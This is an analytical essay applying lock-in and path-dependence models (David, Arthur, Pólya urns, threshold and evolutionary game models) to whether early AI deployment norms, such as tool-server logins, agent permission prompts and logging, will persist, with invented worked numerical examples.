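# Do lock-in models predict which early deployment norms for AI systems will persist?

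## What is a deployment norm, and when is one locked in?

A deployment norm is a usual way of releasing, configuring or supervising an AI system that many developers or operators follow. Developers build the models and the applications around them; operators run those applications for their own staff or customers. Many of these norms concern AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop: the system plans a step, acts through some tool, reads the result and carries on. A program that offers tools to agents, say a search through a company's files, is a tool server. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, which the AI developer Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Any of these practices could be a norm:

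- A tool server asks for a login before it answers.
- An agent asks its user for permission before it acts.
- An operator keeps logs of what its agents have done.

Each norm has an obvious opposite (leaving the server open, letting the agent act without asking, keeping no records) that could just as easily become standard practice.

Several writers expect early practices of this sort to last. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls early technical and governance choices "foundational imprints" that leave lasting traces in later models and their deployment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists the related risk that informal patterns among AI agents become hard to change once enough agents follow them. Both draw on older work in economics and sociology about why some practices outlast the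 reasons for them.

### Defaults, standards and laws

A default is the setting that applies when the user or operator chooses nothing. One developer can set a default alone, but a norm exists only when many people follow it. The two coincide when people keep the default. If a coding agent ships with permission prompts on and most users turn them off in the first week, the default is for the agent to ask permission, but the norm is to let it act without asking.

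Norms are less formal than technical standards and laws. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) points out that a norm can shape behaviour without anyone writing it down. Some norms also appear in law, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. A technical standard is a published specification that lets separately built parts work together. It can set out how a tool server should check a login while most operators run servers that check nothing. A law is a rule that a state enforces, and a statute could require operators to keep logs whether or not any did so before.

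The literature mostly treats norms as something nobody designed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes them as the unplanned result of people's interactions, and reports the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's argument that nobody can rewrite a social norm as simply as a legislature rewrites a law. Deployment norms differ in that a developer who changes a default changes what happens for every user who never touched the setting. Such a central revision, in which one party changes a norm for many users at once, has no counterpart in norms like table manners, and it is the main reason to doubt that the older models apply to deployment norms.

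### Coordination games and social dilemmas

Whether a norm can lock in depends on what each follower gains by following it. In a coordination game, each actor does best by matching the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner at either of two restaurants. They gain only if they pick the same one, so meeting at either is a stable outcome. The philosopher David Lewis built his account of convention on problems of this kind. He treats a convention as an arbitrary solution that keeps itself going because nobody gains by departing from it while the others conform. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the standard example of greetings. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works if the group settles on one.

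The stable outcomes need not be equally good. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 2 each if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets 0. Anyone who hunts hares gets 1, whatever the other hunter does. If both hunt hares, neither will switch alone, since that means going from 1 to 0, though both would gain by switching together.

In a social dilemma, by contrast, each actor gains by defecting, although all would be better off cooperating. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators might get 2 each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the partner 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only stable outcome of a single round, even after an early run of cooperation. A bad practice in a pure social dilemma can therefore last indefinitely without an early lead, and a model of early leads isn't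 needed to explain why it persists.

The boundary is less firm than this suggests. According to the encyclopedia's entry on social norms, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that an established norm of cooperation turns the dilemma into a coordination game. People come to prefer cooperating when they expect others to cooperate and believe that others expect it of them. Two outcomes are then stable, and which one a group reaches can depend on its past.

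Logins look mostly like a coordination game, because an operator who requires a login loses every client application that cannot supply one. Logs are closer to a social dilemma, since the operator pays to store and check them but much of the benefit goes to outsiders who want to reconstruct an incident. Permission prompts fit neither model very well, because whether one user's agent asks before acting matters little to other users. If prompts persist, the reason is probably habit or the default setting.

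### Path dependence and David's three conditions

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, not only on present costs and preferences. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. His later paper, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David 2000), formally defines a path-dependent process as a random process whose long-run distribution of outcomes depends on its own history. Other processes eventually reach the same outcome, or the same distribution of outcomes, wherever they began.

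Researchers often study such processes with agent-based models, which specify how individual actors choose and then derive or simulate the collective result. ("Agent" here means any modelled actor, such as a typist or a firm, not an AI agent.) For example, a modeller might simulate a thousand server operators who choose an access practice one after another. Each operator copies the most common practice among the servers they can see, unless they strongly prefer another. The modeller then repeats the simulation with the operators in a different order. If the final practice changes between runs while costs and preferences stay the same, the process is path-dependent.

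Lock-in is a state that adopters do not leave individually, even if they would be better off moving to another one together. David deliberately uses the term neutrally, to mean a system's entry into a region around a stable outcome that it can leave only after an outside shock. That outcome may be the best available. Others use the term only for bad outcomes. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which studies how people come to rely on AI, argues that social lock-in produces self-reinforcing norms that leave the group worse off.

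In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) named three conditions that produce lock-in and traced all three to the spread of touch typing in the late 1880s.

**Technical interrelatedness** means that the parts of a system have to fit one another. For example, a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout. According to the economic historian Puffert, none of the gauge-specific railway equipment of the early nineteenth century is still in use, but the gauge survives because track and wheels wear out at different times and each replacement must fit whatever remains.

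**Increasing returns to adoption**, which David calls "economies of scale", make an option more attractive as more people use it. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave other offices more reason to buy the machines.

**Investments that are hard to reverse.** Retraining typists was expensive, but changing the keyboards fitted to typewriters became steadily cheaper, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

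Under the third condition, the side that is easier to change adapts to the side that is harder to change, and this applies to software too. Code and staff routines that assume an open tool server are like the typists' training, while a default setting, which a developer can alter in an update, is like the keyboard. David also stressed that decentralised decisions held QWERTY in place. No one owned the whole system of makers, offices, typists and typing schools. That part of his explanation doesn't apply where a single firm controls most of a system. Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents. They describe informal patterns becoming locked in in open environments, which have no central authority, and contrast these with deployments in which one organisation can reach every agent.

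### Three degrees of path dependence

Economists dispute whether QWERTY is an inferior keyboard layout, and the dispute produced a useful classification. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis sort cases of path dependence by whether past events led to a worse outcome and whether anyone could have avoided that outcome.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but leaves nobody worse off. For example, someone parts their hair on the left one morning and keeps doing so for life.

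In second-degree path dependence, a choice turns out badly, but it was not a mistake given what anyone could have known at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with a hypothetical version of the contest between two videotape formats, VHS and Beta, in which buyers settle on VHS and regret it when Beta later proves to be the better format.

Third-degree path dependence requires an avoidable error. Suppose most buyers preferred Beta from the start but didn't know that others did too, and a small early lead made VHS dominant. Or suppose everyone now knows that switching to Beta would more than repay its cost, but nobody switches because everyone else owns VHS. (They think VHS actually won because it offered longer recording times.) They argue that only this kind of path dependence conflicts with standard economics, and that it should be rare because anyone who sees the error can profit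 by correcting it. For example, the owner of the better format could sell below cost until enough buyers had joined.

David rejected the scheme, objecting that its degrees grade outcomes by efficiency, whereas path dependence is a property of the process that leads to them. He also thought the third degree was close to incoherent, because if everybody would gain even after paying all the costs of arranging a switch, rational people would already have switched. And because the scheme counts only errors still worth correcting, it ignores what people spend on living with or undoing a choice they might have avoided.

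The degrees are useful for deployment norms mainly as a warning. Evidence that an early choice had lasting effects establishes only the first degree, but readers easily mistake it for evidence of the third.

### Why persistence does not prove lock-in

A norm can last simply because it is good, even without an early lead. People brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to. Likewise, if operators keep logs because logs help them fix their own faults, logging will persist regardless of how many others do it.

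A norm may also persist because users have never opened the settings page, or because they are wrong about one another's views. In one study described in the encyclopedia's entry on social norms, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Beliefs like these could keep a practice of refusal going even if hardly anyone favoured it.

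A powerful party may also want the norm. A developer that earns more when its agents run without interruption has a reason to keep prompts rare, and its users' preferences may have little influence on that decision.

The test that separates lock-in from these is a question: would adopters switch if they could all move together? David describes the typical case as one in which individuals are content to go on as they are, though they would be happier doing something else if everybody else did it too. That description has two halves, and both must hold. Suppose $N$ adopters all use option A. Let $u_A(n)$ be what each user of A receives when $n$ adopters use it, let $u_B(n)$ be the same for option B, and let $c$ be what it costs one adopter to convert. A costly lock-in requires

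$$u_B(1) - c < u_A(N) \quad \text{and} \quad u_B(N) - c > u_A(N).$$

Suppose a hundred operators each get 10 from an existing practice. An alternative would give each of them 14 if they all used it, but a lone user would get only 4, and converting costs each operator 2. An operator who switched alone would end up with 2, while each would end up with 12 if they all switched together, so the old practice is locked in. If converting cost 5, switching together would leave each operator with only 9. They would then keep the old practice even if they could act as one, because replacing it would not be worth the money.

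The test includes adopters' conversion costs but assumes they can coordinate at no cost. Liebowitz and Margolis would add the cost of arranging the joint move. If that came to 3 per operator in the first case, the gain would vanish, and they would call the old practice efficient. The looser test, which leaves out this cost, is better for a question about persistence, because the cost of coordinating is what keeps a locked-in norm in place, and a central revision may bring it close to zero.

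| Why the norm persists | Would one adopter switch alone? | Would all switch together? | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is good | No | No | A change in costs or needs |
| Nobody has looked | Yes, once shown the alternative | Yes | Information |
| A powerful party wants it | Often not allowed to | Perhaps | That party's decision, or its loss of control |
| Social dilemma | No | Yes, but each would then slip back | Enforcement |
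| Costly lock-in | No | Yes, and they would stay | A joint move |

Theory gives some guidance on when the last row should occur. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that an industry does not get trapped in an inferior standard if its firms have identical preferences and complete information. With incomplete information it can, because no firm is sure that the others would follow. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), they studied cases where users can only switch gradually. The first to switch bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with the installed base, the users already committed to the old option. So a norm can persist even when everyone agrees that an alternative is better.

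### Three predictions

To say that lock-in models predict which deployment norms will persist could mean any of three things.

1. **Some norm will lock in.** Tool servers, for instance, will settle on one way of handling access, and operators will not abandon it one by one.
2. **A particular option will be the one.** The servers will settle on open access, say, and not on logins.
3. **It will last for a certain time.** Open access will hold for months, or for a decade, after something better becomes available.

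A model can predict that one option will dominate without predicting which one. David cites a theorem by the economist W. Brian Arthur and two co-authors showing that, under unbounded increasing returns, one option's share will approach the whole market with probability one. Nobody can say with similar certainty before the process starts which option that will be.

David argues that a system leaves a locked-in state only when something outside it changes the incentives. His example is American telephone regulation, which microwave transmission began to undermine in the 1950s and which ended in the break-up of AT&T. A model of adopters copying one another leaves out such shocks, so predicting how long a norm will last also requires an estimate of how often they occur. For AI systems, these shocks include a developer's decision to change a default.

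## How does an early lead become lock-in?

The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, whose theorem David cites. Arthur first set it out in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. He showed that economists' general assumption at the time, that markets choose the best technology, holds only under certain conditions.

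### Two types of adopter

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. When a user's old equipment wears out, they permanently switch to whichever technology gives them the higher payoff at that moment. Half the users, called R-agents, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, called S-agents, have one for B. Each user's payoff also depends on how many people have already chosen the same technology.

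| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-agent | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of agents who have already chosen A and B. An R-agent would get $a_R$ from A and $b_R$ from B if nobody else used them, and $a_S$ and $b_S$ are the same payoffs for an S-agent. R-agents prefer A, so $a_R > b_R$, and S-agents prefer B, so $a_S < b_S$. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds $r$ to its value for R-agents and $s$ for S-agents. When both $r$ and $s$ are positive, there are increasing returns to adoption.

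An outside observer knows all of this except the order in which people's old equipment will wear out. To that observer, the next person to choose is equally likely to be an R-agent or an S-agent. This is the only source of chance in the model, and Arthur's "small events" are those the observer doesn't know about. Arthur gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may keep to either side of the road. The small events there might include a dog running into the road or the timing of a traffic light.

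Suppose an operator can run a tool server with open access (A) or require a login (B). R-agents are operators who publish public information and find logins a nuisance. S-agents are operators who hold customer records. More client applications support a kind of server as it becomes more common, so each server adds 0.5 to the payoff of the next operator who picks the same kind ($r = s = 0.5$). R-agents prefer open access by 2.2, and S-agents prefer logins by 3.2. These numbers are invented for illustration.

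### The two barriers

Only the difference in adopters, $d = n_A - n_B$, affects anyone's choice. An S-agent gives up their natural preference and picks A when

$$a_S + s\,n_A > b_S + s\,n_B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

In the same way, an R-agent picks B when

$$d < -\frac{a_R - b_R}{r}.$$

In the example, the first threshold is 3.2/0.5 = 6.4 and the second is −2.2/0.5 = −4.4. Since $d$ is a whole number, S-agents switch to open access at $d = 7$ and R-agents switch to logins at $d = -5$.

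Between these points every operator follows their own preference, so each arrival moves $d$ up or down by one with equal probability. This is a random walk, and it ends at $d = 7$. The next R-agent picks open access as before, but so does the next S-agent, because the larger installed base is now worth 3.5 to them and their preference for logins is worth only 3.2. Then $d$ rises to 8, which makes open access more attractive still, so every later operator chooses it too. A point like this is called an absorbing barrier. The same thing happens in favour of logins at $d = -5$.

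The same operators with the same preferences can produce different outcomes depending on the order in which they arrive. Suppose there are fourteen operators, seven of each type. If the R-agents all come first, $d$ reaches 7 before any S-agent arrives, and all fourteen servers end up open. If the S-agents all come first, all fourteen require a login. If the two types alternate, seven servers are open and seven require a login.

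### How likely each side is to win

Let $h(x)$ be the probability that A eventually wins when the current difference is $x$, and call the lower barrier $L$ and the upper barrier $U$. The next arrival moves the difference to $x - 1$ or $x + 1$ with equal probability, so

$$h(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}h(x-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}h(x+1).$$

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, which means that $h$ rises in a straight line. It is 0 at the lower barrier, where B has won, and 1 at the upper barrier, where A has won. Therefore

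$$h(x) = \frac{x - L}{U - L}.$$

With barriers at −5 and 7, open access wins from an even start with probability 5/12, or about 42 per cent. A head start of three servers raises this to 8/12, or two thirds, because each server of lead adds 1/12.

Two of the sources misprint this result. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical appendix, prints $(U - x)/(U - L)$ as A's probability when the two types are equally common. This is B's probability, since it equals zero at $x = U$, where A has already won. Arthur's working paper also prints the value for B, with a sign reversed. The correct form of his expression is $s(a_R - b_R)/[s(a_R - b_R) + r(b_S - a_S)]$, which comes to 41 per cent in the example. This differs slightly from 5/12 because the expression doesn't round the barriers to whole adopters.

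A similar calculation gives the average time to lock-in, $(x - L)(U - x)$ adoptions, which is 5 × 7 = 35 from an even start. Five S-agents in a row at the start would cause lock-in after five adoptions, which happens in one run in 32. Half of all runs lock in by the 27th adoption, but about 4 per cent are still undecided after a hundred. Stronger returns bring lock-in sooner. If each server added 1 instead of 0.5, the barriers would move in to −3 and 4, and the average would fall to 12 adoptions. The model counts time in adoptions, so converting these figures to months also requires knowing how fast people adopt.

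Lock-in can also happen well before it shows in market shares. If open access reaches the barrier at the 35th adoption, 21 servers are open and 14 require logins. Open access then has only a 60 per cent share, but every later operator will choose it. After a thousand more adoptions, its share is nearly 99 per cent.

### Arthur's four properties

Arthur compares increasing returns with constant returns ($r = s = 0$) and diminishing returns (both negative) on four properties. He calls the adoption process efficient if no option that adopters passed over would have given higher returns than the ones they chose. The process is flexible if a small change in payoffs can always affect some future choices. It is predictable if an observer can forecast market shares ever more accurately as adoption proceeds, and ergodic if different sequences of small events almost always lead to the same shares.

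| Returns to adoption | Necessarily efficient? | Necessarily flexible? | Predictable? | Ergodic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | No | No |

Lock-in can be inefficient even when chance plays no part. Suppose that all adopters are alike, and that A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth 8 plus 0.5 for each. The first adopter picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later adopter picks A for the same reason. The hundredth adopter gets 19.9 from A, but would have got 57.5 from B if everyone had chosen B. Nobody starts using B because it is worth only 8 with no users.

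The tool-server example can also go wrong, though less severely. Each S-agent is 3.2 better off if all operators use logins than if all use open access, and each R-agent is 2.2 worse off. Logins are therefore better on average, but they still lose five times in twelve. The R-agents would not agree to a joint move away from open access, however, so this is not a costly lock-in by the test in the previous section. Arthur's barriers establish only the first half of that test, that no agent would leave alone.

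**Inflexibility** means that small incentives stop working once an option has locked in. Suppose open access is 100 servers ahead. An R-agent gets 50 more from open access because of the installed base, plus 2.2 from its natural preference, so a subsidy for logins has to exceed 52.2 to change its choice. For an S-agent, the subsidy has to exceed 46.8.

A much smaller subsidy is enough at the start. A subsidy of 1 for logins moves the barriers to −3 and 9, which cuts the chance that open access wins from 5/12 to 1/4. With a subsidy of 2.3, slightly more than the R-agents' preference, every operator picks logins. After five adoptions the lead sustains itself, and the subsidy can stop at a total cost of 11.5. Reducing an open-access lead of 100 to 6, where S-agents would again choose logins without a subsidy, means paying 94 operators in a row. That would cost about 2,470 even if each received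 only the minimum needed to choose logins, and open access would still win 11 times out of 12 from a lead of 6.

Arthur concludes that timing is all-important under increasing returns, and advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process toward it at the start. He also warns that trying to keep two options in balance puts policy on a "razor-edge", because a small subsidy to the option that has fallen behind has no effect and a large one drives out the leader. Companies can exploit the same asymmetry, and Farrell and Saloner found that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently.

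**Unpredictability and non-ergodicity** both follow from the absorbing barriers. Before anyone has chosen, a forecaster who knows every payoff can predict that one practice will eventually exclude the other, but can only give a probability, 5/12, that the surviving practice will be open access. The share of open servers goes to either zero or one, so a forecast of 42 per cent, the average over the two outcomes, is certain to be wrong. Under constant returns the walk has no barriers, and $d$ typically grows with the square root of the number of adopters. After a million adoptions, $d$ would typically be about 1,000, too small to move the share noticeably from one half.

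So the model supports the first of the three predictions, that some norm will lock in, but gives only odds for the second. Those odds improve as adoption proceeds. A forecaster who sees open access six servers ahead can give it 11 chances in 12. The forecaster needs to know only the current difference and the payoffs, not how the lead came about.

### When early adopters differ from later ones

Much of this uncertainty comes from the assumption that both types are equally likely to arrive. If they are not, the walk drifts. Let $p_R$ and $p_S$ be the probabilities that the next arrival is an R-agent or an S-agent. The technical appendix gives A's chance of winning as

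$$h(x) = \frac{1 - (p_S/p_R)^{x-L}}{1 - (p_S/p_R)^{U-L}}.$$

From an even start, open access wins 42 per cent of the time when the types are equally common, about 70 per cent when 55 per cent of arrivals are R-agents, and seven times in eight when 60 per cent are. A modest, measurable imbalance among adopters can therefore make a nearly even contest fairly safe to forecast.

Arthur thinks the most common real case is even more lopsided. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and then conditions change. In the model, this is a run of R-agents followed only by S-agents. In the worked example, seven R-agents at the start are enough to make every later S-agent choose open access, though each would have preferred logins if they had chosen first.

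This case seems more relevant to deployment norms than the coin tosses are. The first users of a new kind of software are rarely representative of later users. A hobbyist who connects an agent to files on a home computer needs less protection than a hospital does, and hobbyists may well adopt agents first. If so, whatever suits them is more likely to win in the model, and a forecaster who knows who the early adopters are can often predict the winner. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economics of network effects, uses the term "excess early power" for the general pattern in which early adopters' preferences count for more in the final outcome than later adopters' do.

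### What prevents lock-in

Under diminishing returns, the barriers keep either option from getting far ahead. Suppose each server now subtracts 0.5 from the payoff of the next operator who picks the same option. Once open access is five ahead, even R-agents choose logins, and once logins are seven ahead, even S-agents choose open access. The difference stays between −7 and 5, so after 10,000 adoptions the split is almost exactly even. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. A deployment practice might show diminishing returns if attackers concentrated on whichever arrangement was most common.

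Returns that level off can also prevent exclusion. Suppose the benefit stops growing after the fourth server of a kind. The benefit can never exceed 2.0, which is less than either type's natural preference, so each operator follows their own preference and the two practices coexist. If the benefit stops growing after the sixth server, it can reach 3.0, which outweighs the R-agents' preference but not the S-agents'. Open access can therefore never exclude logins, while logins can exclude open access only if they get well ahead before a second open server appears, which happens in about 7 per cent of runs. In the rest, the two practices share the market permanently.

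For tool servers, the returns to adoption probably level off. An operator needs enough client applications to support the kind of access its server offers. Once all the major applications support both kinds, one more open server adds almost nothing to the appeal of open access. Increasing returns can therefore start a competition between the two kinds of access but run out before either is locked in.

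The lead needed for lock-in may also grow with the market. Arthur notes that if the barriers move apart fast enough as adoptions accumulate, the walk may never reach them. This could happen if operators respond to an option's market share rather than its number of users. A lead of seven servers that is decisive among twenty would be trivial among ten thousand. A large, evenly divided market would then probably stay divided, while one with only a few users could still tip.

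### The urn that settles without a winner

Early chance can have lasting effects even if neither option excludes the other. The Pólya urn, a model in probability theory, starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) applies the model to a society that adds new institutions one at a time, where maroon might stand for a market institution and brown for a bureaucratic one.

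An early run of maroon balls makes further maroon draws more likely, but the proportions soon settle because each new ball changes them less as the urn fills. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between zero and one is equally likely, so the leading colour ends up with more than 90 per cent in only one run out of five. The other colour never disappears. If adoption works like this, early events have permanent consequences, but a newcomer can always find people who use the minority practice.

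The order of the draws does not matter. Page compares two sequences, three maroon balls followed by a brown one, and a brown ball followed by three maroon ones. Each has probability 1/20 and leaves the same urn. He therefore argues that "path dependence" is too strong a term for the urn, since its future depends on which events have happened and not on their order. He also denies that increasing returns are either necessary or sufficient for path dependence. He thinks constraints, such as limited space or money, often cause it, because choosing one option shuts out others.

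The outcome changes if the chance of drawing a colour is no longer proportional to its share. If the chance is instead proportional to the square of the number of balls of that colour, an urn with 60 maroon balls and 40 brown ones gives a maroon ball 69 per cent of the time, so the maroon share tends to rise and one colour eventually takes over. If it is proportional to the square root, the chance of maroon is 55 per cent, below its current 60 per cent share, and the urn drifts back towards an even split. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) analyses the more general case, in which the strength of the feedback determines whether a monopolist emerges and chance events early in the market generally determine which one.

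Evidence that operators copy one another is not enough to show that a deployment norm will lock in. In Arthur's model, operators who prefer the losing practice eventually give it up, but in the basic urn model a fixed proportion of newcomers keeps choosing it. An early lead is consistent with both models. Data on how operators' choices respond to each practice's current share could distinguish them.

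Both models also leave out ways in which a lead might disappear. *History Matters* points out that firms in the urn model take no strategic action, such as cutting prices to gain market share. Adopters never reconsider their choices. Page states a theorem that if a process has a finite number of states, follows fixed rules and can get from any state to any other, its long-run distribution does not depend on its history. The theorem does not apply to Arthur's model because the process cannot leave a locked-in state. If operators occasionally changed their practice by mistake or as an experiment, the process could leave that state, and there would be long spells under one norm or the other instead of permanent lock-in.

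### Adopters who wait for each other

Adopters in Arthur's model look only at past choices. Farrell and Klemperer think this fits technologies that improve with use better than it fits networks, whose members also benefit from people who join later. Foresight can strengthen an early lead. In the worked example, an S-agent who arrives when there is one open server would pick a login, but if that operator expects the next hundred operators to follow the current leader, open access is the better choice from the start. Arthur's 1989 article also notes that rational expectations can make lock-in worse.

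Foresight can also prevent lock-in. Suppose two groups would both gain from a new practice, and each can see what the other does. The first group adopts it because it knows the second will then want to follow. Farrell and Saloner use this reasoning to show that well-informed firms with identical preferences do not get trapped. In theory it extends to any number of adopters, but Farrell and Klemperer doubt that it holds for long chains, because the first of a hundred operators would have to trust that the second will trust the third, and so on.

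When that trust is missing, people wait. Farrell and Klemperer describe two versions of this, using animal comparisons from Farrell and Saloner. Horses tied to one another don't wander far because none can move alone and, without a way to coordinate, staying put is the obvious choice. Penguins know they all want to dive for fish, but each would rather not go first because the first one in is the most exposed to predators.

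In a model by Ostrovsky and Schwarz, which Farrell and Klemperer summarise, a little uncertainty about timing is enough to stop a change that everyone wants. Two operators each get 10 while both use the old practice, and would each get 14 if both used the new one. While only one has switched, that operator gets 4 and the other gets 9. Each picks a date to switch, but the actual date may slip a little. An operator that aims slightly later gets 10 instead of 4 during the delay if it would otherwise have switched first, and 9 instead of 14 if it would have switched second. The gain is 6 and the loss 5, so an operator prefers to delay whenever its chance of going first exceeds 5/11, or about 45 per cent. The two operators' chances add up to 100 per cent, so at least one has a chance of 50 per cent or more and prefers to delay. No date for the switch is therefore stable, although both operators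 would gain 4 from it.

A standard with an installed base can end too soon, as well as last too long, for the group as a whole. Farrell and Saloner use "excess momentum" for cases in which newcomers move to a new standard and strand those who committed to the old one. Suppose ten new operators each gain 1 by choosing logins, and ten existing operators each lose 3 because client applications drop support for open servers. The newcomers switch, and the group is 20 worse off.

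Farrell and Klemperer list several circumstances that make switching easier, some of which are common in software. A converter can connect old and new systems. Users can also adopt both systems at once, as when a server accepts clients with and without a login, so the first to switch loses little. When the number of users grows rapidly, the installed base is smaller relative to future users and has less influence on what they choose. A large adopter changes others' incentives more than a small one does, and its switch can make it worthwhile for them to follow. A developer that can reset a default for many users at once is an extreme case of a large adopter.

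## Can a model say which convention wins and for how long?

Adopters in Arthur's model choose once and never reconsider. Operators of real systems can change their minds later, as people do in evolutionary game theory models, and they differ in how many others they want to see move first, as people do in threshold models.

### A crowd of a hundred

A person's threshold is the number of others who must do something before that person will do it too. The economist Thomas Schelling used thresholds to study when residents leave a neighbourhood because others of their own race are leaving. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that such a process may have several resting points. The sociologist Granovetter extended the idea to riots, strikes and the spread of innovations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

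His example is a square with 100 people who might riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person whose threshold is 1, the average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51. The same person still breaks the first window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second.

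The same arithmetic applies to 100 server operators who would each start requiring logins once enough others did. All 100 end up requiring logins in one population, but only one does in another that differs by a single operator's threshold. A forecaster could not distinguish the two populations by surveying operators' average attitude toward logins, and would need to know every operator's threshold.

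In general, let $F(x)$ be the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower, and let $r_t$ be the share who have joined by time $t$. Then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

and the process stops at the first point where $F(r) = r$. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 people. As the spread of the curve increases, the final number of rioters creeps up to about six. Then, at a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100.

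The equation also shows why there is a tipping point. With a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, the crowd left to itself stops at about one rioter. But $F(r)$ equals $r$ again at a little over 14 people, and above that point each round has more rioters than the last. If someone could get 15 people to start together, nearly everyone else would follow.

Crowds drawn from the same population can behave differently by chance. Suppose 1 per cent of a city has each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather at random. In 37 per cent of crowds nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. In another 14 per cent one person has a threshold of 0 but nobody has a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd with the average mix of one person at each threshold.

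It is unclear how fragile this makes real groups. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the collective result less sensitive to such gaps. In the altered crowd, one more person joining on a whim brings the total to two, which satisfies the people with threshold 2 and restarts the chain. If each of the 99 bystanders has a 1 per cent chance of joining this way in any round, the chance that none of them does so in a given round is only 37 per cent.

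### Errors and risk dominance

Evolutionary game theory builds this kind of randomness into its models. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players choose the best reply to a sample of others' recent choices, but occasionally make mistakes. In a similar model that Kandori, Mailath and Rob published the same year, players respond to the current choices of the whole population. The survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) explains that "mistakes" may also stand for deliberate experiments, or for newcomers who don't know the history.

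Without mistakes, such a population settles on one convention, determined by its starting point, and stays there. Mistakes make it possible to leave any convention, but over a very long period the population spends nearly all its time in the one that takes the most simultaneous mistakes to upset. Economists call that convention stochastically stable.

Suppose operators deal with one another in pairs, and each either leaves its servers open or controls access with a login. The payoffs, again invented for illustration, are these:

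| Payoff to an operator who is | The other is open | The other is controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 3 | 2 |
| Controlled | 0 | 4 |

Operators do better if all are controlled (4 each) than if all are open (3 each). But if a share $p$ of the others is controlled, an open operator gets $3(1-p) + 2p = 3 - p$ on average, and a controlled one gets $4p$. Control is therefore better only when more than 60 per cent of the others already use it ($4p > 3 - p$).

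The open convention is therefore risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice when others are equally likely to pick either option. In that case, open access has an expected payoff of 2.5 and control has 2, so open access is safer for an operator who has no idea what others will do.

Suppose ten operators each prefer control if at least six of the other nine use it. If all ten are open, six must switch by mistake in the same round before any of the rest has a reason to follow. If all ten are controlled, four mistakes are enough to give the other six a reason to switch, because each of them then sees only five controlled operators. Open access is stochastically stable because it takes more mistakes to leave than control does.

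### How long is the long run?

The chance that several operators err in the same round falls very quickly as errors become rarer. If each operator errs independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of four simultaneous errors is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^4$, and the chance of six to $\varepsilon^6$. The average waits, in rounds, are as follows.

| Chance that an operator errs in a round | Wait for four errors, which can end control | Wait for six errors, which can end open access |
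|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 | 6,800 |
| 5% | 970 | 363,000 |
| 1% | 500,000 | 4.9 billion |

(The conventions themselves last somewhat longer, since a group split six to four may fall either way.)

As errors become rarer, the predicted advantage of open access over logins grows. Open access lasts about 90 times as long as logins when operators err 10 per cent of the time, and about 10,000 times as long when they err 1 per cent of the time. But the wait for a group to switch conventions also grows. If operators reconsider once a week and err 5 per cent of the time, a group that starts with logins would keep them for about 20 years before a switch became likely, and a group that starts with open access would keep it for about 7,000 years.

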